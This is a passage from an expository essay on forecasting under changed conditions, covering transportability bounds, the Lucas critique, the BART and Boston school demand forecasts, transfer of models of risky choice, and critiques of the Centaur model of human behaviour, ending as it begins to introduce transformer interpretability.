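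Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently robust agent. This would be valuable to an expert, but it requires knowing that the agent is robust, which is what she wanted to find out. Their theorem also doesn't cover decisions that change the environment, such as sending a pneumonia patient home, although they expect to be able to extend it.

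### Bounds on the worst case

When the selection diagram shows that data from the old domains can't determine a model's error in a new one, an expert can still ask how large that error could be. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, call this *partial transportability*. Their method searches all the causal models that match both the data and the diagram for the one in which the predictor's error in the new domain is largest. That error is the tightest possible upper limit, given the assumptions.

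They illustrate it with an outcome Y that depends on ten causes and a hidden disturbance. A sensor W records the disturbance, and a later record Z copies Y nine times out of ten and W otherwise. The sensor is almost always right in the two old domains and no better than chance in the new one. The table shows the error rates of three predictors.

| Predictor uses | Old domain 1 | Old domain 2 | New domain |
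|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the sensor W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The later record Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor that uses the sensor has the lowest error on the old data but fails in the new domain, as with the river gauge. The causal predictor is stable but mediocre. The best predictor uses only Z, a consequence of the outcome, because according to the diagram the way Z arises doesn't change. The worst-case limits on error follow the same order, at about 90% for the predictor with the sensor, 20% for the causal one and 5% for the one that uses Z. The theorem about direct causes still holds, but it covers shifts that may alter everything except the outcome's own mechanism, and here the expert has ruled some of those shifts out.

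Jalaldoust and colleagues also tried images of coloured digits, in which colour goes with the correct answer in 80% or 90% of the training images. The worst-case error was about 95% for a model with ordinary training and 65% for invariant risk minimisation, which is still worse than guessing. A predictor they trained repeatedly against the worst case ended up using the digit's shape, with an error of about 25%, the best possible on this task. They note that the comparison is unfair to the other methods, which could not use the diagram.

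An alternative is to forecast transfer error from a model's performance across many earlier domains, as economists have done for risky choices. The bounds of Jalaldoust and colleagues need fewer domains but more knowledge, and they narrow as the expert is willing to rule out more. In the drug example, 60% of the second city's patients are old. If she knows nothing about the drug's effect on them, it could be anything from −1 to 1, and the average effect lies between −0.56 and 0.64, a range too wide to be useful. If she can defend claiming that the drug doesn't harm old patients there and helps them no more than in the trial, the range is 0.04 to 0.22, which contains the true value of 0.10. But if she leaves the arrow to recovery out of the diagram, the upper and lower limits are both 0.22, which is above the true value.

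## Forecasts of policies not yet tried: a new railway and a new school system

In the sixteen prediction tasks, nobody changed their behaviour because of a model. Economists who advise governments have a harder job, because they have to forecast what people will do under a policy that doesn't exist yet, and the policy gives people reasons to behave differently.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the large economic models of his day could not predict the effects of untried policies, even though they forecast the next few quarters well. Their equations summarised how firms and households had behaved in the past. But people act on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the equations describe. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

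One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm pays 14% interest (the rates are Lucas's and the prices are invented). Using the machine for a year costs 100 + 14 − 85 = 29. The government then refunds 10% of the price of new machines, so the firm pays 90. If firms expect the refund to last forever, the machine will be worth 85% of 90 after a year, because anyone can still buy a new one at the lower price. The yearly cost is 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, a saving of 2.9. If firms expect the refund to end after a year, the used machine will be worth 85, and the yearly cost is 102.6 − 85 = 17.6, a saving of 11.4.

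So the same refund is about four times as strong an incentive if firms believe it is temporary. In Lucas's calculation, switching on a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one has 4.5 times the effect that the standard method implied, because firms also delay investment while they wait for the credit to return.

The other famous example is inflation. In Lucas's model, producers see the price of their own goods and have to guess whether a rise means higher demand for them or just general inflation. Output then follows this rule:

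output = trend + θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly producers respond to what looks like higher demand, and θ is the share of price surprises that comes from demand for particular goods. If people expect 2% inflation and θβ is 0.5, output is 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation. An economist with data from such years will find a stable relationship and may advise the government to keep inflation at 4%. But then everyone expects 4%, and the gain disappears. The slope, θβ, can also change. If the general price level has the same variance as the prices of particular goods, θ is 1/2, and if government policy triples the variance of the general level, θ falls to 1/4.

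Lucas added that practitioners seemed to know that their equations drifted. They ignored most data from before 1947 and kept refitting the equations to recent years. This gave good short-term forecasts, but those forecasts were no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. The equations drifted because the people in the data changed their behaviour.

The usual remedy is a structural model, which describes what people want and what options they have, and derives their behaviour from both. The economist assumes that a new policy changes people's options but not their preferences. The third of the four conditions, that the mechanisms stay the same, rests on this assumption. Lucas expected β to be "reasonably stable" over time but did not prove it, and he thought no conceivable model could forecast how people would respond to policies that the government had not explained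 to them.

### A formula for choosing how to get to work

In the early 1970s the San Francisco area was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Its planners expected 258,500 riders in 1975 (apparently per weekday), about double the actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

At the time, planners mostly used *gravity models*. They divided a city into zones and assumed that the number of trips between two zones grows with the zones' size and falls with the travel time between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. The economist Daniel McFadden, who describes the project in ACCESS Magazine, thought this too coarse. Adding up trips by zone loses the link between a person's circumstances, such as whether she has a car available, and her choice. A gravity model is also of little use for forecasting demand for a kind of transport that the city does not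 yet have.

McFadden modelled individual travellers. Each person gives each option a *utility*, a score for how good it is for her, and picks the option with the highest score. The score has a part V that depends on measurable things such as time and cost, and a part that varies from person to person. If the second part is independent across options and follows a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the share of people who choose option i is

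P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

This is the *multinomial logit* model. Suppose that past choices between car and bus give V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.3 × dollars. The weights are easy to interpret. An hour costs 3 points and a dollar 0.3, so these commuters would pay $10 to save an hour, which an expert can compare with what they earn. With invented times and fares, the model then gives a forecast for a train that nobody has ridden:

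| Option | Minutes | Dollars | V | Share before the train | Share after the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | 4 | −2.70 | 65% | 41% |
| Bus | 60 | 1 | −3.30 | 35% | 23% |
| Train | 45 | 2 | −2.85 | – | 36% |

The forecast is possible because the model treats the train as a new combination of travel time and cost, and commuters have already shown how they value both. It therefore assumes that 45 minutes on a train are as unpleasant as 45 minutes on a bus.

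The formula also keeps the ratio of car users to bus users at 1.8 after the train opens, so the train takes the same proportion of passengers from each. An expert might object to this, because a train probably competes more with buses than with cars. Economists call this property of the formula the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* and have since developed models without it.

### Right for the wrong reasons

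McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and a larger group in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden describes it as a loose gravity calculation "with a dollop of BART boosterism". His team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

This is an impressive result, but McFadden admits that his team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, so they underestimated how much access to stations by car or bus mattered. They also overestimated how many people would keep using buses. Presumably the first error raised the forecast for BART and the second lowered it. One would expect a formula in which a train takes passengers from cars and buses in equal proportion to overestimate bus use, though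 McFadden does not say that this was the cause.

McFadden said in his Nobel lecture that the team was "lucky to be so accurate", given the standard errors of its forecasts (quoted in Pathak and Shi, 2014, *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*). An expert who had approved the model beforehand could honestly have vouched for a range around 6%, and perhaps for the claim that 15% was too high, but not for the reasons behind the forecast, because some of them were wrong.

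A single number is also a weak test, since many wrong models could have produced 6.3%. The forecast does show that modelling individuals can predict better than a gravity model, and random utility models became standard in transport planning and spread to marketing and political science. But according to the BART article in ACCESS Magazine, few later forecasts for rail systems in other American cities came close to the actual numbers, even though McFadden's methods had been published.

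McFadden also came to doubt that people weigh options as the theory describes. For example, drivers pay more attention to parking charges than to the falling value of their cars. He thinks the forecasts are often approximately right anyway, because people learn rules of thumb that keep them from acting clearly against their own interests. If so, the model can forecast adequately on average even though its mechanism is wrong in detail, and an expert needs to know when its forecasts will stop being good enough.

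### Boston changes the menu

A more demanding test came in Boston four decades later. From 1988 to 2013 Boston had three school zones, and families ranked the elementary schools in their zone, those within a mile of home and a few open to the whole city. The mayor wanted children to attend schools closer to home, partly to save money on buses. In 2013 the city adopted a plan that gives each address its own menu of every school within a mile, the nearest schools in the better performance tiers and a few others. For an average child entering K1, the earlier of two kindergarten grades, the change removed sixteen schools from the menu, added two or three and kept nine.

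The economists Parag Pathak and Peng Shi had supplied the forecasts that officials used to compare the proposals. They then refitted their models to the latest data and published new forecasts in January 2014, before families submitted their first choices under the new plan. The timing matters because researchers who already know the outcome can try several models and report the one that fits, or lean towards it without noticing. Critics had complained that economists seemed to favour structural models on principle, without showing that the models predict anything.

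Boston was also a good place to learn what families want. Each family ranks schools, and a computer tentatively gives each child a place at their first choice. If a school has too many applicants, those with the lowest priority are rejected and apply to their next choice. This continues until every child has a place or has run out of schools on their list. Mathematicians have proved that no family can do better under this procedure by misstating its preferences, and the city told parents so, so the lists should be honest. Because the rules are public and exact, Pathak and Shi could also rerun the assignment for any set of lists.

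### Three ways to predict a family's list

They compared three models:

- *Logit*: a family's utility for a school is a score for the school itself, plus weighted terms for walking distance, whether a sibling attends, whether the child is already enrolled there, and similar features, plus a random part.
- *Mixed logit*: the same, but some of the weights vary from family to family.
- *Rule of thumb*: families put their child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then (for children learning English) suitable language programmes. After that they prefer schools in a better tier and, within a tier, the closest one. There is nothing to fit.

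The rule of thumb was a serious alternative because the school system had used similar ideas in its own analysis. The mixed logit took too long to fit before the deadline, so the researchers fixed its variables in advance and computed its forecasts later. It performed almost the same as the plain logit in every comparison, so the rest of this account leaves it out.

For each of fourteen neighbourhoods and two kindergarten grades, K1 and K2, they forecast the outcomes that Bostonians had argued about: a child's chance of getting into a school in the top two tiers if the family ranked such schools first, the average distance to school, and the number of children left without a place after the first round.

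To forecast these outcomes, they also had to predict who would apply. They took the previous year's applicants and adjusted the numbers using trends from 2010 to 2013. They wrote down what they expected to find, based on a trial run in which they used 2012 data to predict 2013. They expected the logit to beat the rule of thumb on every outcome, and every model to make larger errors than it would if it were exactly right.

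### What happened

Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, compared the forecasts with families' actual choices. The table shows the errors, first with the forecast applicants and then with the real ones. Each figure is the square root of the sum of squared errors over the fourteen neighbourhoods, so dividing it by 3.7 gives a typical neighbourhood's error.

| Outcome | Rule of thumb, forecast applicants | Logit, forecast applicants | Rule of thumb, real applicants | Logit, real applicants |
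|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to good schools, K1 (percentage points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Access to good schools, K2 (percentage points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Distance to school, K1 (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Distance to school, K2 (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Children without a place, K1 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

The logit clearly performed best in K1. In K2, the grade in which compulsory schooling begins, it was no better than a rule with nothing fitted to data, and worse on two of the three outcomes. Its forecasts also greatly understated the uncertainty. For the number of K2 children without a place, its 95% interval contained the true figure in only two of the fourteen neighbourhoods.

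The trial run showed no sign of this. The logit's error for K2 access was 5 points, compared with 31 for the rule of thumb, and the logit did badly on K1 access. The trial run was the best held-out test available because it used one set of menus throughout, but its results wrongly suggested that K1 would be the harder grade to forecast.

When the researchers put the real applicants into the models, the logit beat the rule of thumb on all six outcomes, though only narrowly on the number of children without a place. The rule of thumb's error for K2 access rose from 13 to 22. Its earlier good result had come from a wrong forecast of applicants offsetting wrong predictions of their choices, much as McFadden's two errors had offset each other. The researchers could find this out in Boston because they had kept the parts of the forecast separate and had fourteen neighbourhoods to compare.

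### Preferences held, roughly

To test whether the reform had changed families' preferences, they refitted the logit to the choices families made under the new plan. If preferences had changed, the refitted model should have predicted much better, but it did about the same. For access to good schools, the error in K1 was 7 points with the refitted preferences and 5 with the original ones. In K2 it was 13 and 12.

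This is good evidence for the assumption that economists worry about most, but only for the combined forecast, not for each weight. Having a sibling at a school multiplied a family's odds of preferring it to another school by about 8 in the 2013 data and about 14 in the 2014 data. The weight for how much more families in richer areas care about a school's maths results was clearly negative in 2013 and clearly positive, and larger in size, in 2014. An expert who used the 2013 model to explain why richer families care less about maths results would have been explaining a pattern that had reversed in the 2014 data.

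The logit was also poor at predicting individual choices. Its best guess of a K1 family's first choice was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 59% for the rule of thumb and 93% for a random guess. It was better at predicting the totals for each school, which are what matter for planning how many classrooms to open. To match the real distribution of first choices in a neighbourhood, 20% of the choices it forecast would have to move to a different school, compared with 41% for the rule of thumb.

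### The children who did and did not apply

The largest source of error was the forecast of who would apply. Even when the researchers used families' real lists and forecast only the number of applicants, the error for K1 children without a place was 22, as large as in the full forecast.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| K1, new applicants | 2,652 | 2,313 |
| K2, new applicants | 2,196 | 1,875 |
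| K2, children already in the system | 1,482 | 2,051 |
| K2, share classed as learning English | 30.8% | 14.6% |

Pathak and Shi guess at whether they could have foreseen these errors, but warn that nearly anything looks foreseeable afterwards. They think they might have caught the error about children already in the system. They had assumed that such a child keeps the same programme code from one grade to the next, but the school system sometimes changes the codes. The drop in new applicants surprised them because numbers had been rising. Either there were fewer children of that age in Boston or more families had chosen charter, private or suburban schools, and they could not tell which from the data. If more families had chosen other schools, a larger model that included the decision to apply might have helped.

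The last error came from a new English test that made fewer children eligible for language programmes. A separate office of the school system had introduced it, and the staff who worked with the researchers did not foresee its effect. So others in the organisation probably had the relevant knowledge, but they were not checking the forecast.

### Would the city have chosen another plan?

A forecast can have large errors and still rank the options correctly, which may be all a city needs. Boston considered eight plans, counting the old one. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the seven it didn't adopt, so Pathak and Shi used a logit with the real 2014 applicants and choices as a stand-in for the truth. They counted how often other forecasts put two plans in the opposite order from the stand-in on one of the outcomes.

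Forecasts that used old preferences but real applicants reversed 5% of the comparisons. Forecasting the applicants as well raised this to 16%. The rule of thumb reversed 32%, and tossing a coin would reverse 50%. In the Allston-Brighton neighbourhood, the original type of forecast gave K1 children a 96% chance of access to a good school under the plan Boston chose, higher than under all but one of the zone plans. The stand-in for the truth gives 78%, lower than under every zone plan except the old one. Pathak and Shi conclude that Boston might have chosen differently with a better forecast of applicants, though access was only one of several things the city cared about.

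They recommend running such forecasts with several applicant pools and reporting whether the ranking of plans stays the same. An expert who can't foresee a new English test can still find that the ranking depends on how many children apply for K2, and tell the city before it decides.

### What an expert could have vouched for

Before the reform, an expert could have been confident about how the computer assigns places, since the procedure is exact and the school system publishes the priorities. She also had good grounds for trusting the model's estimates of families' preferences. The new menus mostly removed schools, and about four fifths of the schools on an average new menu had been on the family's old one. Families had been ranking these schools for years, so the model rarely had to predict choices about schools they had never considered. The BART forecast, in contrast, was about a railway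 that was new to every commuter in the data.

The main risk Pathak and Shi named in 2014 was that families' choices might depend on how the city presents the schools. They had reason to worry, because a field experiment in Charlotte had shown that simple information about schools affects parents' choices, and Boston's new website displayed each school's tier prominently. The effect turned out to be small, however. The rule of thumb, which assumes that tiers dominate, predicted that more than half of families would put a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35% did.

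The researchers were most worried about invariance, which roughly held. The forecast went wrong because of inputs that the model of preferences did not cover. This fits a pattern in their review of other tests. Economists fitted one model only to the control households in a randomised trial of a Mexican school subsidy, and its predictions tracked the measured effects. The trial kept everything except the subsidy the same for both groups, so the model only had to predict how households would behave. Simulations of airline mergers, where costs and competitors can also change, predicted ticket prices poorly.

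Forecasts made without a theory can fail too. Pathak and Shi mention a team that measured how students affect each other's grades without using a structural model, then used the estimates to design better groups. The estimates did not adequately predict what the new groups did. In laboratory studies, such as those of choices between gambles, experimenters decide who takes part and what the options are, so a wrong forecast can be attributed to the model of preferences itself.

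## Predicting risky choices in experiments not yet run

Laboratory experiments on choices between gambles avoid much of what spoiled the Boston forecast. Many research groups have run them, so researchers can test a model fitted to one group's data on data from dozens of others. These experiments are therefore a good way to check whether a theory of preferences predicts choices in a study it was not fitted to, and whether anyone can know beforehand how large its errors will be.

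Experimenters often measure a *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that a person finds as good as a gamble. If someone finds a guaranteed $40 as good as a coin toss for $100, her certainty equivalent for the toss is $40.

### Prospect theory and one gamble

The standard economic theory, *expected utility*, assumes that people turn each prize into a utility and average the utilities using the true probabilities. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory* because people's choices departed from this in regular ways. In a common version, a gamble that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise has the value

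w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

- v(z) = z^α for gains and −(−z)^β for losses
- w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The first line describes how people value money, and the second how they distort probabilities. If all four free parameters equal 1, the value is the average payoff.

Suppose a person with α = 0.8, γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8 (invented numbers) is offered a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. Her w(0.1) is 0.176, so she treats the chance as if it were nearly 18%. Since v(100) is 39.8, the gamble has a value of 7.0, and the sure amount with the same value is 7.0^(1/0.8), or about $11. She therefore prefers the gamble to a sure $10, its average payoff. With the same parameters and a 90% chance, w is 0.749 and the equivalent sure amount is about $70, so she would take a sure $75 over a gamble that pays $90 on average.

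### Forty-four subject pools

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, collected certainty equivalents from 14 papers. The data cover 44 groups of participants, with 72 to 8,906 observations each. Thirty of the groups come from a single study of risk preferences in different countries.

They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two black-box models. A *random forest* averages many decision trees, each of which sorts the gambles into groups by yes-or-no questions and predicts one number per group. *Kernel regression* predicts mainly from the most similar gambles in the data.

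When the researchers trained and tested the models within the same pool, both black boxes had smaller errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but the margin was small. The table shows the average error of each theory, with the random forest's error set to 1.

| Model | Free parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.21 |
| Prospect theory, distorted values only (α, β) | 2 | 1.22 |
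| Prospect theory, distorted probabilities only (γ, δ) | 2 | 1.08 |
| Prospect theory, all parameters | 4 | 1.06 |

Most of the improvement over expected utility comes from allowing for distorted probabilities, which we can learn only from a model whose parts have separate meanings. But this table alone gives no reason to prefer a theory to a random forest.

### A forecast that never looks inside the model

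Andrews and colleagues also worked out how to forecast the size of a model's error in a new subject pool. Their procedure treats the model as a sealed box:

1. Fit the model to one pool and measure its error on each of the other 43. Repeat this for every pool, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors.
2. Put all the errors in one list and find the value that 95% of them do not exceed.
3. Forecast that the error will stay below this limit when somebody fits the model to one of the pools, picked at random, and applies it to a new pool.

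The forecast is right with a probability of at least 0.95 × 43/45, or about 91%, if the pools are *exchangeable*, meaning that any of the 45 could equally well have been the last to arrive. With the new pool included, there are 45 × 44 = 1,980 ways to train on one pool and test on another. Under exchangeability, the pair being forecast is equally likely to be any of these. At least 95% of the 1,892 known pairs lie below the limit, so even if all 88 pairs that involve the new pool lie above it, about 91% of all the pairs are still below.

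With n pools, r of them used for fitting, and a cut-off at the share τ of the errors, the guarantee is

τ × (n − r) / (n + 1)

If the range also has a lower limit, τ becomes 2τ − 1. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile therefore has at least an 86% chance (0.90 × 43/45) of containing the new error.

The guarantee holds for a random forest on the same terms as for prospect theory, and it doesn't require anyone to read the model or believe its theory. But someone has to judge whether the pools are exchangeable. Andrews and colleagues point out that exchangeability rules out predictable patterns such as trends over time. It also fails if researchers run experiments mainly where they expect large effects, as happened with an American programme to reduce household energy use.

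They also offer a weaker assumption, that any kind of pool may be up to Γ times more or less common among future pools than among past ones. Calculating the limit on the error for the worst such case makes the limit higher, and the guarantee is then τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²). For Γ = 2 this is 0.95 × 43/48, or 85%.

The guarantee is an average over random pairs of pools, so it could be nearly certain to hold for ordinary studies and much less likely to hold for one with unusual gambles. An expert who knows which kind she is about to run can't use that knowledge in the formula. The guarantee would also have been of little use for the San Francisco railway or the Boston schools, where the data come from before a reform and the test from after it. The method could work there only with a record of many similar reforms, each with a forecast and an outcome.

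### New people and new gambles

When the researchers fitted the models to one pool and tested them on another, the models' ranking changed. The upper limits on error were about twice as high for the black boxes as for the theories. The ranges overlapped, so a black box can do better in a particular case, but the random forest's error was sometimes much larger than prospect theory's and rarely much smaller.

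One might guess that flexible methods learn the quirks of one group of people and wrongly apply them to another. Andrews and colleagues tested this with the thirty pools from the international study, which faced almost exactly the same 27 gambles. The participants differed as much as people in different countries do, yet the error ranges of the theories and the black boxes were nearly identical. The black boxes did badly when the gambles were new. (The sixteen prediction tasks, in which restricting models to causal features did not pay, may have been more like the thirty countries.)

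A toy example from the same work shows why. A study contains a single gamble, a 50% chance of $10, and people value it at $3. Expected utility can fit this exactly with the right utility curve, and a decision tree can fit it with the rule "always predict $3". In the next study, the gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The fitted curve predicts a little under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

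The real data contain similar cases. In three of the pools, the two prizes were the same in every gamble and only the probabilities varied. A simple rule that used only summaries of the gambles predicted that the random forest's error would be about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of these pools, and 1.4 times after training on any other pool. So an expert can foresee much of the forest's extra error from the list of gambles, without examining either model. When the researchers instead trained the models on some gambles and tested them on others, the theories' advantage grew.

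The comparison supports only a cautious conclusion because the black boxes were off-the-shelf methods with default settings, and their disadvantage shrank when the researchers trained on three pools instead of one. In the dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics*, Wu (2026), one of the co-authors, calls the result "suggestive evidence" that the black boxes' advantage within a domain does not reliably carry over to others, which is a weaker claim than that theories generalise better.

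### Theory as an ingredient

Researchers can combine a theory with a learning algorithm. In 2015 the organisers of a choice prediction competition asked for models that reproduced 14 classic biases in people's choices and predicted new choices. In *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) gave a standard learning algorithm inputs taken from the psychology behind the organisers' own model. It reproduced all 14 biases and did better than every other machine-learning entry.

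The organisers' model was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which does not share prospect theory's assumptions. It describes a person who is sensitive to the average payoffs but also imagines a few outcomes of each gamble, sometimes in a biased way. If the person imagines a third of the outcomes as if winning and losing were equally likely, a win that has a 10% chance comes up in about 23% of all the imagined outcomes. Prospect theory would describe a similar error with its function w.

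*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes CPC18, a second contest run by Ori Plonsky, Ido Erev and other researchers. It had 270 choice problems, 150 of them from the first contest. Participants could learn from the results of earlier choices, and some problems did not state the probabilities. Seven entries combined machine learning with behavioural theory. All seven gave the algorithm both the quantities that are important in the theory and the theory's own prediction as inputs.

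An invented example shows why that prediction is useful. Suppose that people value a 10% chance of $100 at $13, while the prospect theory formula above gives $11.40. A decision tree trained only on this gamble also predicts $13 for a 10% chance of $1,000. An algorithm that learns a correction to the theory adds the $1.60 difference to the theory's value of $114 and predicts about $116. Far from the data, the combined model's predictions come almost entirely from the theory, so they include any error the theory makes there.

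Another way to combine them is to train a network on artificial data from the theory before training it on real data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes a language model trained first on 20,000 gambles labelled with BEAST's choices and then on a small set of human choices. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* applies the idea to option pricing, where the combined model did much better than either the economic theory alone or networks trained only on real prices. The theory can be partly wrong, because training on real data can correct its errors wherever there is enough data.

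### A language model trained on psychology experiments

The strongest evidence against the need for theory comes from a much larger black box. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues present Centaur, a model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, into text that included the instructions, what each participant saw and which keys they pressed. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They kept the original network fixed and trained only small added parts amounting to 0.15% of its size.

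They held out data at four levels, from new participants in familiar experiments to a kind of task absent from the training data. Each score is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the participant's actual response, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive models |
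|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the second test, participants travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. The third test seems to reverse what Andrews and colleagues found. The theory-driven model transferred so badly that it did little better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10.

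However, the two kinds of model were fitted to very different amounts of data. Binz and colleagues fitted the cognitive model to the most similar experiment in the collection, which had two options, and used one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur was trained on all 160 experiments, including slot-machine tasks with more than three options, and Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of text. In the gambling study's terms, Centaur's training data covered far more of the space that the new task came from. A black box can predict well beyond one study if it was trained on enough others, but this doesn't show how well it will predict behaviour in a task unlike all of them.

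Centaur's input also includes everything a participant has done so far. On a large dataset of choices between gambles, its predictions scored better than the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best possible score. The researchers attribute this to Centaur's ability to pick up on context. The estimate presumably assumes that a person's earlier choices don't help predict the next one.

To check that Centaur was not just continuing a person's pattern of choices, the researchers also ran it on its own, feeding its own choices back to it. In one slot-machine task it averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people. In a study of economic games, it predicted humans' moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with 35%, much as human participants had done.

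### Odd instructions and superhuman memory

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. They took the four tasks where it had done best and altered the text in three ways. One version removed the instructions, another kept only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J.

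Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or when it was told to choose J. Given only the sequence of keys, it did better on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and does not truly understand the tasks. They add that it was significantly more accurate with the original text, so the context mattered, and that their results do not invalidate the general approach.

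The test with the order to choose J is less damaging to Centaur than it looks, because the transcripts come from people who received the normal instructions, and many of them pressed other keys. A good predictor given both the order and a record of the person ignoring it should stop predicting J. The test with only the sequence of keys is more informative, but partly about the specialised cognitive models Centaur was compared with. Those models used one set of parameters for all participants, and if a list of key presses is enough to beat them on two tasks, they were a weak standard. Beating them is therefore poor evidence that Centaur has captured how people think.

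Other critics looked for things Centaur can do that people can't. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). According to Science (2025), critics objected that it could recall too many digits and respond with superhuman speed, though some researchers valued the collection of experiments behind it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such failures to the model lacking even the most basic limits of human cognition, and argues that its makers did not subject it to severe tests.

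These objections matter more for new conditions than the average scores do. A theory in which memory has limited capacity cannot predict that a person will recall fifty digits, whatever data it is fitted to. A language model has to learn this limit from examples, and nothing guarantees that it will apply the limit in experiments its training data did not cover. The critics could not interpret Centaur, but they could choose tests for it based on what they knew people can't do.

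Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's findings by the time of publication. The developers' original article addresses part of the dispute by presenting the task of turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step for research. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) still objects that the developers treat Centaur's ability to reproduce behaviour as a sign that it resembles the mechanisms of human thought. The asthma and pneumonia example showed that a model can predict accurately while getting the mechanism wrong.

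### What reading a model added

Centaur's developers also used it to improve a model that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. A second language model suggested that participants were picking the product with more good ratings and following the most accurate expert when there was a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

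They then inspected the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula predicted badly. In all of these, participants had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting the good ratings and favouring the better experts. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, while the second, third and fourth like product B. The old rule always predicts B, because it has three good ratings and A has two. The new formula predicts A for a participant who puts more than 80% of the weight on the better experts.

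The readable model's score fell from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored about the same, at 72.5. Nobody has to trust the black box to use the new formula, because people used it to find regularities that the readable model had missed and then worked out what they meant. But the formula was apparently developed and tested on the same choices, so its fit is not evidence that it will hold in another experiment.

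The comparison by Andrews and colleagues measures what theory contributed. Prospect theory restricts how people's valuations of different gambles fit together. Once the data show how people value some gambles, its formula determines its predictions for others, while a random forest can learn almost anything about those others separately. Fitting fewer patterns was not the theory's main advantage, since Andrews and colleagues note that it can come close to most plausible patterns of valuation for gambles with two prizes.

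No expert vouched for a model in advance in this comparison, so it provides little evidence about how good an expert's judgement would have been. But inspecting the formula could have given a warning about large prizes. Under the formula, multiplying the prize by ten multiplies the sure amount by exactly ten, from $11.40 to $114 in the earlier example, whereas economists have found that people become relatively more cautious as the stakes rise. An expert who notices this can tell in advance that a model fitted to small prizes will probably overestimate the sure amount for large ones, though she needs data on large prizes to say by how much.

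## Explanations of trained transformers: do they hold on new inputs?

Centaur's developers used a black box to improve a formula that describes people, while researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to describe the black box itself. They study how a trained neural network computes its answers, write a simpler account that a person can read, and hope to use it to predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

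A trained transformer is in some ways ideal for testing explanations, because researchers can look up every weight, run the network as often as they like and change any part of it to see the effect. The weights stay fixed after training, so the mechanism is the same for every input and an exact explanation would hold for all of them. But the only exact explanation of a large network is the full list of its weights, which nobody can follow. A readable explanation leaves things out, and experts have to judge whether the omissions matter on new inputs.

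### How researchers test an account

Most of the networks in this research are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, such as words or single symbols, and represents each one by a list of numbers. Its *attention heads* pass information between tokens. For each position i, a head computes a *query* vector qᵢ, and for each position j a *key* vector kⱼ. It then takes information from position j in proportion to

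exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

These proportions form the *attention pattern*, which a person can read as a table of how much each token contributes to each other one.

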